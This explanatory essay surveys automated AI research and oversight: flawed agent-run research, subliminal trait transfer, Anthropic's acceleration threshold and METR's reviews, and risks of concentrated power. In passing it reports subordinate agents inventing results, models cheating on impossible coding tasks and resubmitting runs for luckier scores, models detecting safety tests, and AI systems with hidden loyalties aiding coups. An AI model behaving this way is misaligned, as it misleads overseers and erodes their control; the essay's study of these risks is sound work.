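The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented the failures as findings. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the project, called this "a huge leap". A company that believed such a result might abandon a good idea, and people rarely go back to check why they gave something up.

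Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught all five. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. A monitor looking for dishonesty would therefore have found little to flag in the finished work, and an engineer who reran the code should have got the same numbers. The problems were in which evidence the agents chose and what they concluded from it.

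Automated review did better than one might expect. The agents could consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the graders' objections but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or rejects everything. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports.

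The study is small, with two questions and five runs. Two runs were pilots with the model's extended reasoning turned off, and another repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and failed in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, a view they disclose. The team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5, which may do better.

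A top conference paper is also a demanding standard, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier research is this open-ended. Companies can make a lot of progress by improving well-defined scores. The study is better evidence of the kind of mistakes agents make than of how often companies accept them. The graders caught these flaws because they knew the questions extremely well. A busy research lead reading a one-page summary would have been much less likely to catch them.

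### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person could read all the training data and still miss some flaws. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. In a typical experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

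The effect appeared only when the teacher and the student shared a base model, the general model from which a developer makes more specialised versions. A company would meet this condition if it used one version of a model to write training data for another.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, questioned how general the effect is. LoRA adapts a model with little compute by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. The researchers reproduced the effect with LoRA for more animals than the original study had, but it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

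The effect also largely depended on the student getting the same standing instructions in the test as in training. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers with matching instructions but in 13 per cent without them. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is fragile. They could not examine the original study's most consistent results, which came from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

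Newer experiments suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word, because the effect can occur without LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference by changing its internal activity instead of instructing it, and the preference reached the student even when they trained the whole model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found the same for owls, cats and dogs, with a single run for each. When the teacher had only been given an instruction, training the whole model still transferred almost nothing, so how the teacher acquired the trait matters a great deal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found the effect in models that process images, and it grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

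Filtering the data may not be enough to prevent this. In earlier studies, none of the filters tested reliably detected or removed such hidden biases. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, made some progress by comparing a dataset's text with clean reference text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which teacher model had produced the dataset, and 0.46 when they didn't. A company usually knows which of its models produced a dataset, so its situation should be closer to the first case.

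A preference for wolves is harmless, and most of these experiments used small models and brief extra training. It is unclear whether a more serious fault would be passed on in a frontier training run, which mixes the teacher's data with much other data. For now, the findings are a good reason to record which model wrote which data, but they are weak evidence that faults are already spreading this way inside companies.

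### Why safety results are harder to check

The chance of an undetected flaw probably varies a lot between kinds of research. If an agent claims to have made training faster, engineers will soon find out whether it did, but they may have no comparable test for a claim to have made a model more honest. Suppose each engineering result has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and each safety result has a 5 per cent chance. A conclusion that depends on 20 safety results would then be about as likely to contain a flaw as one that depends on 100 engineering results.

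Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will speed up research on capabilities more than research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning give an agent a clear score to improve, which developers can also use as a reward in training. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define, let alone score.

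A capable model may also recognise a safety test and behave better during it than elsewhere. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that measurements of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested the model was aware of being tested in 29 per cent of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1 per cent. Experiments alone also cannot settle some questions in alignment because they are conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

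If people can't read all of the agents' work, they need an AI overseer they can trust, and building one is an alignment problem. Faster capability research would increase the need for such an overseer, and slower alignment research would delay its development. Chan and colleagues argue more tentatively that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

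Bowkis and colleagues explain why this could matter even if every agent is honest. A capability researcher can measure roughly what she cares about, but an alignment researcher can't safely put a powerful model in a dangerous situation to see what it does. She has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how weaker models behave, and judge how far it applies. Later experiments eventually correct bad judgements in most sciences, but a company might discover an error in its alignment research only after it has deployed a dangerous model.

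They also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is in a test. If agents also begin to invent the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

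Lermen overstates the contrast when he says a model can't fake high performance on capability tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Still, a program that only appears to work usually fails once people use it, while a dishonest model may appear honest for a long time. The claim that safety is harder to verify is convincing, but the prediction that it will fall behind is less certain because progress also depends on how much money and computing power companies put into safety research.

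### Automated alignment research with clear scores

The best evidence against Lermen's prediction comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. Each behaviour already had public tests, so the agents had scores to improve.

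For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a method, train the small model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. It also kept one test hidden from the agents to check whether an improvement was real.

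The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the hidden test and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The tests covered several versions of each problem, which mattered because the result did not generalise when agents tried to improve just one test.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it, and the agents' winning score was inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the tests, let agents search for promising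 methods and then refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's score on a safety audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This suggests that developers can sometimes correct a known behavioural fault without repeating a large training run. But the agent was optimising for this audit, and the result covers only the ten failures that the audit measured.

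Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so the researchers required each agent to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported method. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

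The study shows that agents can do useful safety research when people have already agreed how to measure success. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed without such a measure, though not all their questions were about safety. The agents' success therefore seems to depend more on how easily people can score the work than on whether it concerns capabilities or safety. Lermen could reply that the most important safety questions are the hardest to score, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such questions.

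They also point out that some failures have no tests, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring. Agents then have no score to improve. One remedy they propose is to train a model on past generations' failures to predict which new ones the next generation will have, so that people can write the tests in advance.

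## Capability gains that company tests fail to measure in time

Companies also use tests to decide when a model has become too capable for their existing safeguards. For most of 2026, Anthropic could not determine from tests whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress. On 10 November the company announced that it had met its threshold for this speedup, a conclusion it based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

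### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with the threshold, and strengthens its safeguards if the model has reached it or soon will. It publishes its findings in a system card, which describes one new model and its tests, or in a risk report, which covers several models.

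If the stronger safeguards take four months to build, the company has to either predict four months ahead when a model will reach the threshold or keep the model out of use until the safeguards are ready. If its tests detect an ability only once a model has it, the company has to hold the model back, which puts it at a disadvantage while competitors keep going.

It is especially hard to test how much AI speeds up a company's research. Testers can check whether a model can break into a computer by giving it one to attack, but to measure a speedup they need to know how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

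### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research, as Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One is replacement, meaning a model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is acceleration, meaning the company makes two years of normal progress in one.

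To meet the policy's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

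OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar thresholds in the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks. OpenAI's lower level applied when a model helped every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. Its higher level applied when a model was a superhuman AI researcher, or when a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted several months. Google DeepMind's lower level applied when AI had substantially accelerated progress, but the framework gave no figure for this. Its higher level applied when a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

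Requiring acceleration to be sustained before it triggers a response prevents false alarms, but it also delays the response when the acceleration is real. At five times the normal pace, a company that waited three months to be sure would have made 15 months of normal progress. Anthropic's policy avoids this delay by allowing the company to act when it expects sustained acceleration, though this makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

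Most of the published evidence on acceleration concerns Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. OpenAI has said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### What happens at the threshold

Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2* of an online summary of a Claude system card, the new version puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

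The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. This position is defensible, because a pause by one company might only let less careful competitors take the lead. But it leaves no automatic safeguard if the company measures a capability gain too late. When Calvin raised the change, chief executive Dario Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to Mythos. Those decisions count in Anthropic's favour, although a company can reverse a voluntary decision more easily than a commitment.

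Anthropic's plans for automated research include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or models. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It has finished one item, an automated system that searches for ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates the system's completion to 6 October, almost three months early. It protects against misuse by outsiders but does little to help staff understand research done by agents.

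Anthropic slowed down after announcing that it had met the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei said that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Staff will also have to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

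### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, and it can then no longer show how much better a new model is. If one model scores 97 per cent and its successor 99, the successor might be slightly better or vastly better. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers, rose from about 20 per cent to saturation in fifteen months.

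METR's time horizon measure is reaching its limit sooner than expected. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To estimate it, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. It found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

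Suppose a model had a time horizon of exactly 16 hours in April, and the horizon kept doubling every four months, which is Anthropic's estimate of the recent trend. By December, a new model would have a horizon of 64 hours. If METR used the same tasks, it could only report "at least 16 hours" for both models, so its results would not show the fourfold gain.

Longer tasks would measure models that have outgrown the existing tests, but they are slow and expensive to make. Someone has to design a task that would take a skilled person several weeks to complete, find a reliable way to score the answer, and usually pay people to attempt it. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may already be able to complete them.

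Some tests have no obvious ceiling. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results show continuing improvement where scores on other tests have flattened out, but only on a task where someone has already chosen the goal and a computer can score the answer.

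### Faulty tests

A test can also hit a ceiling because it has errors. Suppose it marks correct answers wrong on 10 of its 100 problems. A model that solves every problem would score 90 and appear unable to do a tenth of the work. If the company has set its warning threshold at 95, no model will ever reach it, however capable.

Other faults make scores too high. A model may have seen some of the problems during training, or a test may accept a program that only appears to work. A company that finds such faults may be tempted to distrust even accurate high scores.

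Faults in automatically scored tasks are common. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen about 1,700 SWE-bench problems and discarded 68 per cent of them, mostly because the instructions were unclear or the tests could reject valid solutions. The faulty training environments that Anthropic found this spring suggest that such tasks are still hard to build correctly. Faults matter more as models improve, because impossible problems make up a growing share of those the best models still fail.

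### Staff surveys

By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed with its conclusion, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

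The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available to staff was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, all 16 would have answered "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any number.

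Five of the 16 survey participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong here, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

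The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It told staff that their replies were a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge how AI affected their own work. In its 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

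METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

Suppose people spend 20 days of a 100-day project choosing what to do and 80 days carrying it out. If agents cut the 80 days to 8, the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. A survey about replacing researchers would not detect this speedup, because nobody has lost their job to a model. The example leaves out time spent waiting for computing power, which could make the real gain much smaller.

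### Models that judge models

Anthropic also uses Claude to evaluate its own Claude models, as in the session success rates described earlier. In another test, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

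Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative. But a Claude judge may prefer suggestions that resemble its own, and newer models' suggestions may resemble them more. People could check for this bias by judging a random sample of the same moments themselves.

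### What eight times as much code implies

In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code merged per person that Anthropic had published. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything to match the benefit they get from AI.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on it, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time sensibly. He then used a standard formula from economics:

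uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula, known as Cobb–Douglas, assumes that extra coding can partly make up for a lack of other work. Making this substitution somewhat easier or harder hardly changes the answer, which depends more on other assumptions. If other work is a severe bottleneck, for example, people would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding much more than eight times as fast. That would free a lot of their time for the other work, so their overall gain would be similar.

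| Assumption about the new code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| As useful as the old code, line for line | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3–2.7 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.8–2.1 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and about half the code has little value | about 1.6 |

The last row applies Kwa's simplest formula to an estimate from his colleague Nate Rush, who thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times. Rush found a doubling of researcher uplift plausible but objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure. AI also makes it easy to write things that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa uses the economist Tom Cunningham's term for these, "Cadillac tasks", and gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

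Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. He acknowledges that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his math but a second person did not.

An uplift of 2.5 would not have met Anthropic's threshold, because research also requires computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

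With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require AI to automate more than 90 per cent of coding. His estimate was therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that the company was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI.

The same formula shows a weakness in the threshold. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling. Anthropic's policy separates AI's contribution from that of computing power in order to detect AI that improves itself. The cause matters less for human oversight, since people have to keep up with the whole fivefold increase.

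### How Anthropic's finding changed

Anthropic's published findings changed considerably between April and November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Finding on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Well short of a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| July | Opus 5 system card | Threshold not crossed |
| August | Risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 times |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | Acceleration of at least 1.5 times |
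| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration of about 1.7 times |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected models and overall progress |

The last two findings are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress. The rows are not all comparable, though, because Anthropic's policy changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes.

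The official answer stayed the same, but Anthropic was less confident about Mythos Preview than about any previous model, according to Section 1 of the online summary mentioned earlier. The company saw gains above the earlier trend in April but attributed them to causes other than AI.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reexamined the August finding with access to the unredacted version. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

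In October, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, a legal document for investors, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a new version a week later, the company added that this had already occurred. It has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Acceleration is hard to notice early. Suppose a company's models normally improve by one point a month on some index, and individual models often land up to three points above or below the trend. The pace then doubles to two points a month. After three months, the newest model is three points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After six months, it is six points above, which is hard to dismiss. If scores lag research by three months, the company becomes confident nine months after its research sped up, by which time it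 has done 18 months of research at the old pace.

### METR's measurement and its limits

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the pace of capability gains. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and answers, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

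The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends well below and well above the threshold of 2, so this measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

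The result also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

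It also matters which models are counted. The index includes three internal models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Anyone limited to public models would therefore have noticed the acceleration later than the company could.

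METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times without AI. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

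METR gave little weight to staff polls, in which employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress could also be faster than the index indicates if AI takes over more of the research.

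Readers can't check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

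### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

By November, the main disagreement had shifted from whether Anthropic's progress had sped up to how much of the speedup comes from AI and whether each better model will accelerate research further.

The argument for a strong feedback loop is that a better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does even more. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. The report surprised some people who had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own interpretation of the report rather than METR's, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its acceleration threshold.

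The loop may be weak because the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling researcher uplift from 3.5 to 7 would raise the overall research speedup only from 2 times to about 2.9 times, unless the company also got more computing power. People still set the direction, and METR found that AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than making major contributions on its own. Easy gains from automated coding may also run out once AI writes nearly all the code.

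The weak-loop argument is more persuasive about the long run than about the next year, because even a loop that eventually fades could take a company through several generations of models faster than its staff can learn to oversee them. But the evidence for a strong loop covers one company over about a year, and much of it is secret.

### Measurements that would help

Anthropic could test Kwa's estimate with data it probably already has. Measuring how much time researchers now spend on coding would show whether his assumption about the balance between coding and other work is realistic. Staff could also compare a random sample of AI-written code with human code that does the same job, and judge how much of the AI-written code the research needed. If most of the extra code were padding or unnecessary tools, Rush's lower estimate would be more plausible.

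Evaluators could use a different check for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 by running old and new models from several companies on new private tests, with the same methods for all. If Anthropic's older models did better than their original scores suggested, the estimated acceleration would shrink. If its newer models kept their lead on tests that nobody had trained for, the higher figure would be more credible.

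In its review of the February report, METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing power a company needs to reach a given level of performance. If that amount starts to fall faster, the company is finding better methods faster, regardless of what it spends on chips. Researchers can measure this in small experiments, so they don't have to wait for the next large model. METR also suggested tracking what companies spend on different inputs to research.

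None of these measures proves that AI is the cause. The clearest test would be to assign AI tools to projects at random, as METR did in 2025, but METR has since found that developers like using AI too much for such a trial to work. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period might offer a partial substitute, because staff could compare how many experiments they complete before and after they get a new model. However, two weeks is too short to affect the quality of the next model, and researchers might distort the comparison by saving their hardest work for when the wait ends.

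The clearest sign of the feedback loop's strength will be whether research speeds up again with each new model. The loop is weak if the pace levels off near twice the old rate even as the models improve, and strong if it rises to three or four times that rate without matching growth in computing power or staff. If the loop is strong, people will have had even less time to check the work that produced the evidence.

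## Concentrated decisions and what outsiders can see

A monitor can check whether agents follow their instructions, but not whether anyone should have given those instructions. As agents do more of the research, a few people may be able to direct work that used to need hundreds of colleagues, any of whom could have objected. Outsiders may not notice, because companies use their strongest systems internally first and the law gives governments only limited information about that use.

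### Fewer people who could refuse

Suppose a company's leaders want to use its best model for a project that most of the staff would oppose. If people do the research, the leaders need engineers to write the code, prepare the data and run the experiments. Any of them can ask what the project is for, refuse to work on it, or report it to the board or a regulator. If agents do the work, most of these engineers may never hear about the project.

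If the project needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing to take part or reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. If five people and a large number of agents can do the same work, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The real difference could be larger, because leaders would pick five people they trust, or smaller, because people in a large organisation often assume that somebody else will speak up.

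Monitoring the agents doesn't help here, because they have permission for everything they do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies this argument to governments as well as companies. People seeking to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but they would need them less if AI systems could do those jobs. The paper warns of AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. Exclusive access is the hardest of these to detect with technical tests, because it requires no fault in the model.

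Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. It lists autocracies that rely on AI among the challenges this could bring. Courts, legislatures and elections would still work at their usual pace, so a group could gain a great deal of power before any of them could respond.

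### How much work one company could direct

The September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues estimates how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Then:

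10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers, at a company that now employs at most a few thousand. The paper allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that models as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its capacity for research, although it also has customers to serve. But even 1 per cent of the capacity would equal about 200,000 researchers.

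A small lead could also grow. The paper uses a quantity called r, the returns to research effort, to describe what happens once AI does all the research. If r is above 1, better AI produces further improvements faster than they become harder to find, and progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values from those areas, each doubling in the quality of AI software would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take:

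4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate.

These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1, and progress would slow down if r were that low. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data. It is better evidence that a lead could grow quickly than of how much it would grow.

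### The checks that would remain

A company with very few researchers would still have people and organisations that could stop its leaders. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and investors can refuse to provide more money. Security staff control access to the models, and at Anthropic a second employee has to approve access to model weights. Regulators can investigate. Companies also need chips, electricity and data centres, which often come from suppliers that could stop providing them.

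Competitors are another check. Chan and colleagues note that if new capabilities spread quickly, no company or country may stay far enough ahead to dominate the others. AI might also surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it surpasses them generally, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

These checks are strongest when a project needs new money or hardware, and weaker when leaders redirect resources they already have. A supplier may see the same electricity use whether a cluster is training a commercial product or running a project the board would never approve. Security staff can stop an intruder but have less reason to stop an executive with valid access. Board members depend largely on what executives tell them, and if fewer employees know about the work, fewer people can correct a misleading account.

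Agents could provide a new check by refusing harmful instructions, as a few did during the July attack on Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems to follow the law. However, Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. The people who direct the agents may also decide how the company trains them. Refusal is therefore useful against a rogue employee but much less reliable against a company's leaders.

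This argument concerns what automation makes possible, and it doesn't imply that any company's leaders intend to misuse their agents. Its weakest step is the assumption that a few people could keep such a large project secret. Whether they could depends on how much outsiders can see.

### Why the strongest systems are the least visible

According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, the most advanced AI systems will exist inside companies before anyone else can use them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Anthropic used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally while it was still training the model. If abilities double every four months, a model that a company keeps to itself for six months could be almost three times as capable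 as anything the public has seen.

Stix and colleagues expect companies to have a growing incentive to keep their models internal. A company can use its best model to automate its own researchers' scarce and valuable work, and so build an even better model. Releasing the model would let competitors benefit too. They warn that a company might use some of its strongest systems only internally and never release them. A rule that takes effect at release would then never apply to those systems.

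Companies still have a strong reason to release good models, because they need revenue from customers. They also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse and detailed disclosures could help thieves or competitors. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't justify telling a government nothing about a model that is already doing important research.

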